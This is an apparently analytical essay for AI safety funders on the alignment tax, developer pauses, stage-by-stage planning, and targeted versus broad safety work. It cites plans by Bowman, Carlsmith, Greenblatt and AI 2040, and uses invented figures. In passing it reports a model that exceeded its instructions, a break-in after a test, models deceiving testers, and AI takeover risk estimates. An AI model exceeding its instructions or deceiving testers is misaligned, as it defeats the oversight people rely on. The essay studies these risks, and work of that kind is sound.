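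These laws require developers to plan and report but don't specify an alignment method, so each developer still has a lot of say in how much alignment tax it accepts. Mowshowitz worries that an unwilling company could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law without changing its behavior. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for SB 53 and a separate scaling policy. He has the same doubt about compulsory testing, since the major developers already test their models and the hard part is making a bad result stop a release.

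Amodei's proposals go further in some ways. He wants risk assessments to cover models that companies use only internally, which matters because a company can automate its own research with a model it never sells. He also wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from being sued. Liability gives companies a reason to use an alignment method, since a company that skips a reasonable precaution may have to pay for the harm. It works best when the harm is small enough that the company survives and victims can sue, so it gives little protection against the worst outcomes.

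In an essay of 30 November, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI propose that developers prove their safeguards are sufficient before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage, Free Press Journal reports. Unlike Amodei, however, Altman and Brockman suggest no way to enforce the limits, as Webtekno points out.

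They would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's published figures also come from its private code, so outsiders can't verify them. Without a measure that everyone can check, each developer could claim its model was still below the threshold.

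### Whether developers pay only when it is cheap

Optimists can argue from 2026 that developers adopt safety methods once incidents make the need plain. Nobody paused in response to the 2023 letter, but OpenAI paused twice within about three months of the break-in. Anthropic wrote in February that it would not promise to pause alone. In November it delayed its next model by six weeks, although its policy didn't appear to require the delay and no rival had agreed to match it.

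Pessimists can argue that developers adopt only what requires little sacrifice. Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise before any competitor had tested it. The pauses lasted weeks, and the companies decide when they start and end. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably expensive, but a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so there were commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve it.

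A low tax doesn't fully explain what happened either. Running its existing monitors on the test that led to the break-in would presumably have cost OpenAI very little compared with training a model, but the company began to take such monitoring more seriously only after the attack. Incidents seem to do the most to increase the use of methods that developers already have and could easily afford.

There is much less evidence on whether developers would adopt alignment methods that make a model permanently slower or less capable. The companies mostly used their pauses to add monitoring, security and staff, and no leading developer has yet had to decide whether to use such a method on its best model. The two techniques that Dung and Mai rated as having a high alignment tax would force that decision. On this evidence, it is reasonable to expect leading developers to accept a delay of several weeks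 when the danger is recent and public, but unwise to rely on them to accept a six-month delay or a permanent loss of performance when a rival is a month behind and has promised nothing.

### Research that lowers the tax

Alignment research lowers the alignment tax when it makes a method faster, cheaper or less harmful to performance. Anthropic recently built an automated system that looks for ways to get past the filters on its models. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the goal was to match or beat the hundreds of people the company rewards for finding such flaws in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. The system is meant to prevent misuse, but the same approach could shorten the search for hidden misalignment, which might otherwise delay a release.

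The fixes that Claude found for ten known faults are closer to alignment. Because they also worked on larger models, a developer would not have to repeat the research for every new system. Developers also have a commercial reason to adopt some methods. Training on human feedback spread through the industry largely because it made chatbots more useful to customers, and no law or treaty was necessary.

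Other research can be valuable without changing the tax:

- **Finding a method that works at a high price.** Proof that an expensive method can align a very capable system makes alignment possible, but developers have the same reason as before to refuse it.
- **Demonstrating the danger.** An experiment in which a model deceives its testers doesn't make honesty cheaper to achieve. It may persuade a developer, or a government, that the tax is worth paying.
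- **Checking other people's systems.** A test that outsiders could run without learning trade secrets would not reduce a developer's own delay. It would let the developer confirm that its rivals had accepted theirs.

Demonstrations and outside checks are technical research that supports coordination, so a funder who splits the budget into "alignment" and "governance" may overlook them.

Lowering the alignment tax can also help people who intend harm. A commenter on Casper's post argued that making safe AI easier to build helps well-meaning developers compete. Casper agreed, but only where the work helps people who are trying to build safer AI, since a terrorist could use alignment methods too.

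The size of the tax affects how much a new method is worth. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 0.5 chance that researchers find a method in time, and then a 0.2 chance that all the developers that matter will use it if the tax is high, or a 0.7 chance if it is low. If the tax is high, raising the chance of finding a method by 0.1 adds only 0.02 to the chance that developers have a method and use it. A project with a 0.1 chance of making the tax low adds 0.025 (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), and so does a campaign for a law if it has a 0.1 chance of raising the 0.2 to 0.7. If the tax is already low, the same 0.1 rise in the chance of finding a method adds 0.07, and cutting the tax further adds much less.

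## How the binding constraint moves from stage to stage

Once research has lowered the alignment tax, funding the search for new methods does more good than lowering it further. Progress in AI can change a funder's priorities in the same way. A badly aligned chatbot is tolerable if nobody relies on it for much, but once AI writes most of a company's software, somebody has to be able to check it. A model that could help win a war attracts the best state hackers, and if several countries have one, they need an agreement.

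The binding constraint therefore changes over time, and a funder who always works on today's weakest condition may have too little time left for the next one. Similarly, the contractor for a tall building orders the lifts before the floors are built, because waiting until people need the lifts would leave the finished building empty while they are made.

### Working back from each stage

A funder can plan the same way:

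1. Divide the coming years into stages, according to what AI systems will be able to do.
2. For each stage, find the binding constraint.
3. Estimate the lead time of the remedy, meaning the time between starting work on it and having it in place.
4. Subtract the lead time from the date when the stage begins. The answer is the latest useful start.

An invented plan might look like this:

| Stage begins | What AI can do by then | Weakest condition | Lead time | Latest start |
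|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Routine research under supervision | Alignment | Work is under way | Now |
| Year 2 | Research that few people can follow | Checking | 6 months | Middle of year 1 |
| Year 3 | Weapons design | Security | 1 year | Start of year 2 |
| Year 4 | Weapons design for several rival owners | Coordination | 3 years | Start of year 1 |

Coordination comes last in the table, but work on it has to start first. Suppose, leaving out checking and security, that alignment has a 0.7 chance of being good enough in years one to three. Coordination has a 0.95 chance in those years, because one developer is far ahead and there is little to coordinate. In year four, the chances are 0.8 for alignment and 0.3 for coordination. The chance of getting through the first three years is 0.665, and the chance of then getting through year four is 0.24, so the overall chance is about 0.16.

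Alignment is the binding constraint in year one. Raising its chance of success by 0.05 raises the chance that everyone gets through the first stage by 0.048, while the same increase for coordination raises it by 0.035. Suppose one team has three years to work. It can either raise alignment's early chance of success from 0.7 to 0.8 or build a treaty that raises coordination's chance in year four from 0.3 to 0.5, but the treaty has no effect unless it is finished.

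| What the team does | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 |
| Three years of alignment research | 0.18 |
| One year of alignment research, then the treaty | 0.17 |
| The treaty from the start of year one | 0.27 |

A funder who backs whichever constraint is binding at the time would pay for three years of alignment research, then start work on a treaty that would be ready in year seven. The treaty is the better choice if it would raise the 0.3 to more than about 0.34. A funder with enough money can do both, with a second team working on alignment at the same time.

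Nobody knows the dates this precisely, but there is still reason to start early. Suppose coordination is equally likely to become binding in year three, four, five or six. If negotiators start work on a three-year treaty at the beginning of year one, it is ready in time in three of the four cases. If they start a year later, it is ready in two, and a year after that in only one. Each year of delay lowers the chance of having the treaty in time by 25 percentage points.

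Waiting for a warning sign, such as a test showing that a model can design weapons, works only if the sign appears early enough to prepare the remedy. A year's warning is enough for a new monitoring system but not for a treaty that takes three years to put in place. Estimates of when to start work on a remedy also need revising whenever AI progress speeds up or somebody finds a quicker remedy.

### Bowman's stages

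Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) sets out what Anthropic, or a company like it, would have to do at each stage. Bowman leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, but the views are his own. His reference point is transformative AI, which roughly means a system that could replace a person in any job people can do remotely, including AI research.

| Stage | The company's best models | Main work |
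|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Not yet transformative | Make early transformative AI useful and reliably harmless; protect the weights; build tests |
| Making the AI systems do our homework | Transformative, but not far beyond people in most fields | Use AI to finish solving alignment; defend against the strongest states |
| Life after transformative AI | Broadly superhuman | None listed |

Bowman thinks alignment can be imperfect in the first stage, because nobody will yet trust AI with the most important decisions and people will probably catch bad behaviour before it causes a global catastrophe. By the end of the second stage, researchers need a complete solution, or something almost as hard to achieve that rules out a catastrophic loss of control. He deliberately left his list for the last stage empty, because he expects people to have made the most important decisions by then.

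When a company reaches a safety level in Anthropic's policy, he wants it to already have strong tests for the next level, because getting a test right takes many attempts. He also wants companies to prepare for a pause well before they need one, since an unprepared company might not recover from it.

When transformative AI first arrives, Bowman would protect model weights against all but the most sophisticated state attacks, and he would add protection against the strongest states' top-priority attacks later. One reader thought AI might already be making researchers more than five times as productive by then, and wanted the later protection, the highest of RAND's five security levels, in place at that point. The reader also expected it to be a heavy burden, particularly for a company that introduced it in a hurry, which is a good reason to start early.

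For anyone planning for the whole world, the method's main weakness is that its stages follow one company's models. A rival could enter the second stage first and skip most of the homework. Bowman includes help for outside defences and for independent bodies that could judge a company's safety claims, but he has no stage in which agreement between rivals is the main problem. The same reader wanted the US government and its allies to enforce a delay of perhaps five years before anyone builds AI far beyond human ability.

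### Carlsmith's three factors

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, has no fixed list for each stage. He looks at the same three "security factors" at every level of capability:

- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop the next level of AI safely.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to tell how dangerous a development would be.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to hold back or change direction when safety requires it.

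He compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where some walls are covered with slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until the path is clear. A better lamp is little use if the explorers can't see the slime, and seeing it won't save them if they can't stop walking.

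This gives a way to find the weakest factor. Suppose a developer could build its next generation of AI in 6 months, but its researchers need 14 months to learn how to make it safe. The developer has to hold back for 8 months. If its rivals are so close that it can hold back for only 3, it is 5 months short. Alignment researchers can reduce the shortfall by finishing sooner, and negotiators can reduce it by getting the developer more time. Whether anyone knows about the shortfall depends on risk evaluation.

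Carlsmith uses the word "waystations" for intermediate goals, such as a worldwide pause or safe AI that can do alignment research. A good waystation should make what remains much easier. He adds that if the world could already pause and lacks only the political will, it's unclear how much help AI would be in bringing a pause about.

### Greenblatt's plans

The developer in that example could wait for 3 months. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how long somebody can wait, which depends on political will.

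| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading AI company, by using up its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Almost nobody; a small team inside a company works with limited computing power | Very little |
| E | Nobody | None |

Plans A and B would cover an 8-month delay. Plan C would cover it only if the company had close to the largest lead Greenblatt considers. If researchers needed three years, only Plan A would comfortably cover the delay.

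Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% in a world with only Plan E. After also considering how likely each situation is, he concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a political campaign has a 1% chance of turning a Plan E world into a Plan A world. It lowers the risk by 0.68 percentage points. If there is a 40% chance that the world will be in Plan D, and a technical team can reduce the risk there by 2 points, the team lowers the overall risk by 0.8 points. A slightly better campaign would reverse the result.

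His plans also show that the weakest condition can differ between two worlds with the same technology. In Plan E, hardly anyone is trying, so the first job is creating political will. In Plan C, the company already has the will, and the problem is doing as much as possible in a few months.

### How long people could wait

In a 2026 essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, says he thinks the first and main bottleneck to waiting is a lack of widespread political will. He thinks this could change quickly as AI starts to affect people's lives.

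Carlsmith argues that restraint may not be as hopeless as people often assume, because a country may do better by holding back if its rivals do too. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Suppose a country values a world it leads at 1, a shared world at 0.7 and a world its rival leads at 0.4. These values are invented. If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, because rushing and winning is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the rival waits, the country should wait too, because waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, while rushing is still worth 0.5.

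So each country wants to wait if the other waits and rush if the other rushes. For both to wait, they need to trust each other, and trust is easier to create than a way to force a country to act against its own interests. But this result depends on how bad each thinks the other's victory would be. If a country values a world its rival controls at 0 and a shared one at 0.5, waiting is worth 0.45 to it, and rushing is better even if the rival waits. A leader who doesn't believe in the danger will also rush.

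Verification is the next obstacle. Advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so governments have a good chance of finding large projects. People improving algorithms are much harder to find. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but automated research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably maintain a pause for a few years, but not for decades.

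Rivals would also have to agree on when to restart. A company can show its safety case to its own government without revealing its secrets to competitors. But if an international body with Chinese staff reviewed an American safety case, the US would expect China to learn any secrets in it, which covert projects could then use. A workable way to approve safer AI is a separate condition, since a treaty could be very effective at stopping AI without having one.

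Waiting also has downsides. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at around 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least some threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A year that cut the risk from 20% to 18% would easily meet that threshold, but one that cut it from 3% to 2.95% would not. Restraint could also concentrate power in whoever enforces it, or lose democracies their lead over authoritarian states. Carlsmith still thinks several years of delay would be worth it, but he disagrees with people who want to give up alignment research and work only on restraint.

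### AI 2040

The most detailed plan for delaying superintelligence is *AI 2040* (2026), which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published in July 2026. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues there published *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040* is their recommendation for avoiding both outcomes. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In their new scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act in time to delay it until 2040.

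Three things hold the plan together:

- **A US-China deal.** The two governments ban runaway cycles in which AI rapidly improves itself, and check each other's compliance. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), they would track 98.5% of AI chips through audited sites, so that neither has to trust the other.
- **Openness about research.** Kokotajlo wants AI developers' ideas to be fully public. He thinks secrecy would make it harder for people to assess the risks and the developers' safety claims.
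- **Spreading AI's power.** 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Kokotajlo, lists wide diffusion as part of the plan. Many people and organisations would share the benefits and the influence, so that the slowdown doesn't leave one project in charge.

AI would improve quickly in the early 2030s. In the middle of the decade, developers would pause at systems about as capable as human geniuses and use the time for alignment research. They would then deploy millions of those systems before anyone built superintelligence.

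The summary gives one to two years for developing the verification technology and assumes about ten years before anyone could assemble enough untracked computing power to cheat. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and verification takes two years to develop, engineers have to start by the beginning of 2028, even if negotiations take no time.

Friedman makes the most serious criticism in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, where he argues that the plan assumes the political change it needs. He reports that its individual authors give it only a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. If these figures can be multiplied, the chance that the deal happens and holds for ten years is about 2–8%. This understates the deal's value, because a deal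 that collapsed after five years would still have gained five years.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues could reply that they are recommending a plan, not predicting that it will happen. Alexander (2026) calls the plan a wish list in *Introducing Plan A*. This answers the charge of naivety, but it doesn't show that work on this plan would do more good than work on Plans C and D. The two plans called A also don't give independent support to a ten-year delay, since Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, cites Greenblatt's forecasting record when he vouches for the people behind Kokotajlo's plan.

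Participants in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement also disagreed about algorithms. One critic fears that someone will publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and chip tracking wouldn't prevent this. The critic would criminalize sharing advanced research outside a vetted group and place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. A defender of the plan answered that it includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and another participant thought about 90% of that progress depends on large-scale computing.

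The critic's remedy also has a weakness. If officials from both countries saw a very efficient method, each government could run it in secret. The deal would then depend on both governments being too frightened of the technology to use it, which is much harder to achieve than an agreement to count chips.

A contributor who had worked on the project for months would prefer to limit computing power directly, which would slow progress in algorithms, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years. Others want even longer, so that there is time to find ways to raise human intelligence first. Kokotajlo replied that raising the whole world's IQ by three standard deviations within 30 years is almost impossible, and that a few enhanced people might simply build superintelligence faster.

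Limits on robots and computing power would be hard to negotiate in any version. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* describes caps that let each country's stock of both grow fourfold a year. By 2032 the US could have 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. The reviewer sees no obvious formula that both governments would accept. China would lose from a per-person limit, which would reduce its lead in robots, and the US would object to caps based on how many robots each country already has.

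The plan could also make preserving ordinary people's power the binding constraint, though it is the condition people worry about least today. 80,000 Hours says only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, in an economy with extraordinary growth. Kulveit and colleagues warned that people could lose their influence this way, because workers who aren't needed can't strike. So a deal that gave researchers ten years to solve alignment would give society perhaps only five to find another basis for ordinary people's power, and wide diffusion of AI would have to work by then.

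### If alignment research becomes cheap

Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research matters so much because human researchers are too few and too slow. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, Claude tried to fix ten known faults in AI models by repeatedly changing how the models were trained and measuring the effect, and it succeeded on all ten. On deception, its best method closed 85% of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If a model started at 60 out of 100, Claude's method would take it to 94 and the human one to 68. The fixes also worked on tests Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had practised on.

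If this kind of research becomes cheap and plentiful, checking it is the most likely next constraint. An automated team might produce 100 fixes a month, of which 5 only appear to work, while the human staff can check 20. If developers use only the checked fixes, they discard 80 a month. If they also use the unchecked ones, about 4 bad fixes get through every month. The study avoided this problem because every fault had a score, but a fault that nobody has thought of has no score. In 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers doubted that they would understand alignment well enough in time, and wrote that it was "even less likely that we'll know we've succeeded".

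Some of the work would also take time, however many researchers there were. If testing an idea means training a model for two months, and each test depends on the previous one, five rounds take ten months. Ten thousand AI researchers can plan the rounds better, and perhaps make some unnecessary, but they still have to run the remaining rounds in order.

For the developer that needed to hold back for 8 months, the benefit of faster alignment research depends on how much capabilities research speeds up. If only alignment research doubles in speed, researchers finish in 7 months instead of 14 and the developer has to wait just 1 month, well within the 3 that its rivals allow. If capabilities research doubles in speed too, the next generation is ready after 3 months and safe after 7, so the developer has to wait 4 months, one more than its rivals allow. If capabilities research triples in speed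 while alignment research only doubles, the wait is 5 months.

Faster research also brings the later stages closer, while governments may take as long as ever to agree. If coordination becomes the binding constraint in the middle of year two instead of at the start of year four, negotiations for a treaty that takes three years to agree needed to start a year and a half before year one. By then, only a smaller agreement is still possible, perhaps one between a few companies or one that uses existing verification technology. Carlsmith thinks AI could help by improving monitoring and verification, but he thinks restraint is probably harder to speed up than alignment research because it depends so much on what people and governments decide.

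## Choosing between targeted and broad work

Timing rules out projects that would finish too late. A funder still has to choose among the rest, and the whole comparison takes six steps:

1. List the conditions for a safe transition.
2. Test each condition. Drop any that has a dependable substitute, and merge any that repeat each other.
3. Estimate the chance that each condition holds, supposing that the earlier ones hold.
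4. Choose the rule that combines these chances into a chance of overall success.
5. Work out when each condition will matter most, and drop any project that can't finish by then.
6. For each remaining project, estimate how far it would raise each chance, calculate the change in the chance of success, and divide by the cost.

Take the earlier invented figures of 0.3 for solving alignment, 0.6 for applying the solution and 0.5 for coordination, and suppose that three projects each cost $10 million. A research programme would add 0.02 to the chance of solving alignment. Work on verifying treaties would add 0.03 to the chance of coordination. A training scheme for the officials who fund alignment research, enforce safety rules and negotiate with other countries would add 0.01 to all three chances. The gains in the chance of success are:

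| Combining rule | Alignment research | Treaty verification | Training officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three necessary | 0.0060 | 0.0054 | 0.0064 |
| Nested (alignment decides) | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Any one enough | 0.0040 | 0.0084 | 0.0081 |

A different project comes first under each rule. Training officials never comes last, which makes it attractive to a funder who doesn't know which rule is right. But its lead in the first row is tiny, while alignment's lead in the second is large. A funder who gives the first rule a 95% probability and the nested rule 5% would rank alignment research very slightly ahead.

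The sixth step should also count any harm the work does to other conditions. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although some approaches need not do so. If the research programme also lowered the chance of coordination by 0.01, perhaps because more governments had AI they trusted enough to use aggressively, its gain under the first rule would fall from 0.0060 to 0.0041.

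### What counts as broad

*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) distinguished broad from targeted attempts to influence the long-term future. Broad attempts, such as improving education for talented young people, rely on unforeseeable ripple effects. Targeted attempts aim at a specific effect or a narrow class of effects, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls in between. Beckstead wrote that no one knew where on this spectrum the best opportunities were.

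By his standard, almost everything an AI safety funder would consider is fairly targeted. Training officials to handle AI is much narrower than improving schools, but it counts as broad here because it makes several of the listed conditions more likely at once. Garfinkel's slides for a 2023 talk, *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, list several kinds of work like this: shortening the path to useful protections, buying time, lowering competitive pressure, and helping institutions make and carry out wise decisions.

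The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes the number of paths through which a project could help from the number of steps along each path. Giving out bed nets prevents malaria through one path with few steps. Promoting peace could reduce the risk of human extinction through countless paths, each with many steps.

A plan can also be broad at one stage and narrow at another. Wiblin (2015), in *What is a ‘broad intervention’ and what is a ‘narrow intervention’?*, gives the example of lobbying for a change in education policy, which has widespread benefits only if one law passes. The training scheme could have the same weakness, because all three of its benefits fail if the officials never get the authority to use their training. A 0.5 chance of that would halve the scheme's expected gain under the first rule. Wiblin adds that people with broad plans often ignore whether the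 later effects are good. Better forecasting, for instance, could help a reckless developer as well as a regulator.

The usual argument for broad work comes from history. Beckstead imagines somebody in 1500 who reads a novel about telephones and wants to help future people communicate quickly over long distances. Drafting telephone designs would be useless, but becoming a teacher or defending science against its political and religious enemies might help. Toby Ord replies that most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed only since about the mid-twentieth century, so targeted work can do far more now than it could then. He also points out that broad work gets tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work.

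Ord seems right about AI, at least for the nearer conditions. Researchers in 2026 can run experiments on the technology that worries them, which nobody could do with telephones in 1500. The comparison with 1500 fits distant problems better, such as how people would keep their influence in an economy that doesn't need their labour. Ord's funding figure covers all broad work, including work with little connection to AI, so it doesn't show that training AI officials is a crowded field.

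### How much broad work has to achieve

Suppose a targeted project could add 0.1 to any one of the three chances. How much would a broad project have to add to each to do equally well?

| Combining rule | Best single target | Gain from adding 0.1 there | Rise in all three that matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three necessary | Alignment | 0.030 | 0.043 |
| Any one enough | The 0.6 route | 0.035 | 0.046 |
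| Nested (alignment decides) | Alignment | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Under the first rule, the targeted project raises the chance of success from 0.09 to 0.12. Raising every condition by 0.043 has about the same effect, since 0.343 × 0.643 × 0.543 is about 0.12. The broad project needs more total improvement, 0.13 compared with 0.10, because raising application or coordination adds less to the chance of success than raising alignment by the same amount. But it needs less than half as much improvement in any one condition.

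In the nested case, better coordination adds nothing by itself, so the broad project must improve alignment as much as the targeted one to be equally valuable. If it added only 0.043 to each condition, it would achieve 43% as much as the targeted project. Broad work therefore loses most of its value only when the other conditions follow from alignment.

The single-bottleneck model can hold even if solving alignment doesn't guarantee the other conditions. Suppose that application and coordination each have a 0.9 chance once alignment is solved. The broad project then has to add only about 0.055 to each condition to match the targeted one. But raising 0.9 to 0.955 means preventing more than half of the remaining failures, which is probably much harder than raising 0.3 to 0.355. It may be fairer to compare the share of failures that each project prevents. The targeted project prevents 14% of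 alignment failures. To match it, the broad one has to prevent about 8% of the failures in every condition if the chances are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, but about 13% if they are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. By this measure, even someone who thinks the single-bottleneck model is only nearly right has little reason to choose broad work.

A broad project can match a targeted one with smaller improvements if it acts on a common cause of the conditions. In the example with a competent and an incompetent world, each condition had an average chance of 0.38 of being met, and adding 0.1 to one of them raised the chance of success by 0.022. To match that, a broad project that improved the three conditions separately would have to add 0.032 to each. A project that made the competent world more likely would have to raise each average by only 0.026, because the improvements would occur in the same worlds. As before, this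 holds only if the project can change the common cause.

### Many points of similar importance

*Every point of intervention*, a December 2025 essay, argues for spreading effort much more widely. It assumes that AGI will kill everyone by default, and recommends that people who want to prevent this pay attention to every plausible place to intervene, including funders, student programmes, journalists, academic norms, governments and alignment research itself.

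The essay describes a conversation with someone who was trying, more or less alone, to get the French government to notice the danger. That person wasn't sure the work mattered, since people in policy tend to think only the US and China count. The essay calls the work valuable, without claiming to know how likely it was to succeed. Broad work of this kind is like a full-court press in basketball, which tires the team and leaves its basket less protected but forces the opponents to make more passes, giving them more chances to lose the ball.

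In the author's example, a disaster requires five independent events, each with a 0.9 chance, so the disaster has a 59% chance. The author warns against treating this as a forecast, since the events probably aren't independent. Lowering one event's chance by 0.1 reduces the risk to 52.5%. Lowering all five by 0.02 does nearly as much, reducing it to 52.8%, and may be much easier. For example, if several funders could each support a dangerous project, it may be easy to persuade the first to refuse and very hard to persuade the last.

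The view that all percentage points matter about equally depends heavily on the assumption that disaster needs all five events, so that preventing any one of them is enough. When every event is likely, cutting the chance of any one by a point reduces the risk of disaster by about the same amount. But suppose survival needs five things, with chances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Adding a point to the first then raises the chance of survival nine times as much as adding a point to the last. Someone who accepts a list like Soares's has no reason to think that all the points matter about equally, unless the items on it have similar chances.

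The essay is more helpful about correlated failures. If failing to persuade governments to ban AGI research makes researchers less likely to stop voluntarily, the author suggests looking for whatever links the two. Perhaps one funder supports both groups, or the danger doesn't feel real to people. Intervening on that link is another option, and often a better one.

The author admits that the perspective "doesn't help much with prioritization", but advises encouraging competent newcomers to start something neglected rather than join an existing effort. The author also says that most plans don't help and many do harm, so neglect alone isn't enough reason to fund a project.

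### The case for concentrating

Spreading out makes most sense when a field has used up its best opportunities. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In 2022 the figures were about 300 and 100. These are rough counts from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and they include only 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. A reader who compared the old and new estimates suggested the count might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

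Even 1,200 technical researchers would be few for a problem this large, so the best opportunities in alignment may be far from running out. But the same is true of governance. If the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already there, a new technical researcher adds 500/600, or 83%, as much as a new non-technical one, before counting how much each condition matters. The field's small size is therefore a good reason to work on AI safety but a weak reason to prefer alignment within it. By the same estimates, the field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so it may not stay small for long.

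Some work produces nothing until it reaches a minimum size. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate technical research areas from a list of 105. The experts scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Eight areas were rated highly important but not tractable on that budget. Some involved security engineering, such as managing the keys that protect model weights, and others involved understanding in detail how models work. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programmes that last several years. A funder who divided $10 million among all eight might get nothing from any of them.

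The survey is less useful for choosing where to concentrate. The top-ranked area, on how abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25 out of 25, but only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. If one of the three had rated its importance 4 instead of 5, the area would have dropped to third. The survey also didn't cover governance, so it can't help compare alignment with coordination. O'Brien and colleagues say readers should treat the results as directional.

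Skills are a better argument for concentrating, particularly for individuals. O'Brien and colleagues encouraged respondents to rate only the areas they knew, and on average each person rated about five of the 105. Most people can't move from one condition to another without becoming much less productive. In the running example, a point of alignment is worth 0.30 and a point of coordination 0.18. If a treaty lawyer would be half as productive in alignment research, her work would be worth 0.15 there, so she should stay in coordination.

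Targeted work is also easier to check. Researchers can measure whether a method reduces deception in a model, but they can hardly measure whether a training scheme has made a government wiser. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in a comment on Wiblin's post, agrees that direct, narrow work is easier to evaluate, but concludes that funders should normally hold it to a higher standard of proof because that proof is easier to get. On this view, weak evidence counts more heavily against a narrow project than against a broad one. He is particularly suspicious of narrow projects with many steps, since a mistake in any step can remove the whole benefit. Much theoretical alignment research might have this structure, so being targeted doesn't by itself make a project easy to check.

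### Worlds where effort matters

A funder also has to decide which possible futures to plan for. In his talk, Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), described three. In a "bumper" scenario, humanity is safe whatever anyone does, like a ball in a bowling lane with bumpers along the gutters. In a "waterfall" scenario, catastrophe comes whatever anyone does. In a "tightrope" scenario, people can cross safely if they are careful. Garfinkel advised people who work on catastrophic safety risks to mostly assume they are in the tightrope scenario. Alexander Saeri explains in his write-up of the talk, *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, that this holds even if that scenario is unlikely, because it is the only one in which anyone can influence the outcome.

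Suppose, for illustration, that the chances are 60% for the bumper world, 30% for the waterfall and 10% for the tightrope. One project would raise the chance of survival on the tightrope by 3 percentage points and another by 2, so they would raise the overall chance by 0.3 and 0.2 points. The first project is better however unlikely the tightrope is, so two funders who disagree about the odds of doom can still agree on which to fund. The 10% matters if they are comparing AI safety with another cause, such as preventing pandemics.

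The advice to assume a world where your own work matters needs more care when projects address different conditions, because one kind of work can make a difference in a world where another does not. If companies would solve alignment anyway, a grant for alignment research changes nothing, but a treaty might still prevent a war. Suppose alignment research makes a difference in 20% of possible worlds and adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival there, while coordination work makes a difference in 50% and adds 1 point. Coordination work then adds 0.5 points overall and alignment research adds 0.4. Someone who assumed a world where their own work matters would compare 2 points with 1 and choose alignment.

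Garfinkel also treats the tightrope as a matter of degree. If humanity needs only weak protections, it is in the bumper world, and if it needs extreme ones, it is in the waterfall world. So he recommends paying most attention to worlds that need demanding but plausible protections. He pictures the risk as a curve that rises as AI becomes dangerous and falls as protections arrive. Even insufficient protections, such as unenforced safety standards or moderately reliable tests, can lower the peak or shorten the dangerous period. This strengthens the case for broad work, because modest improvements to several protections would still be valuable.

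### How the comparison goes wrong

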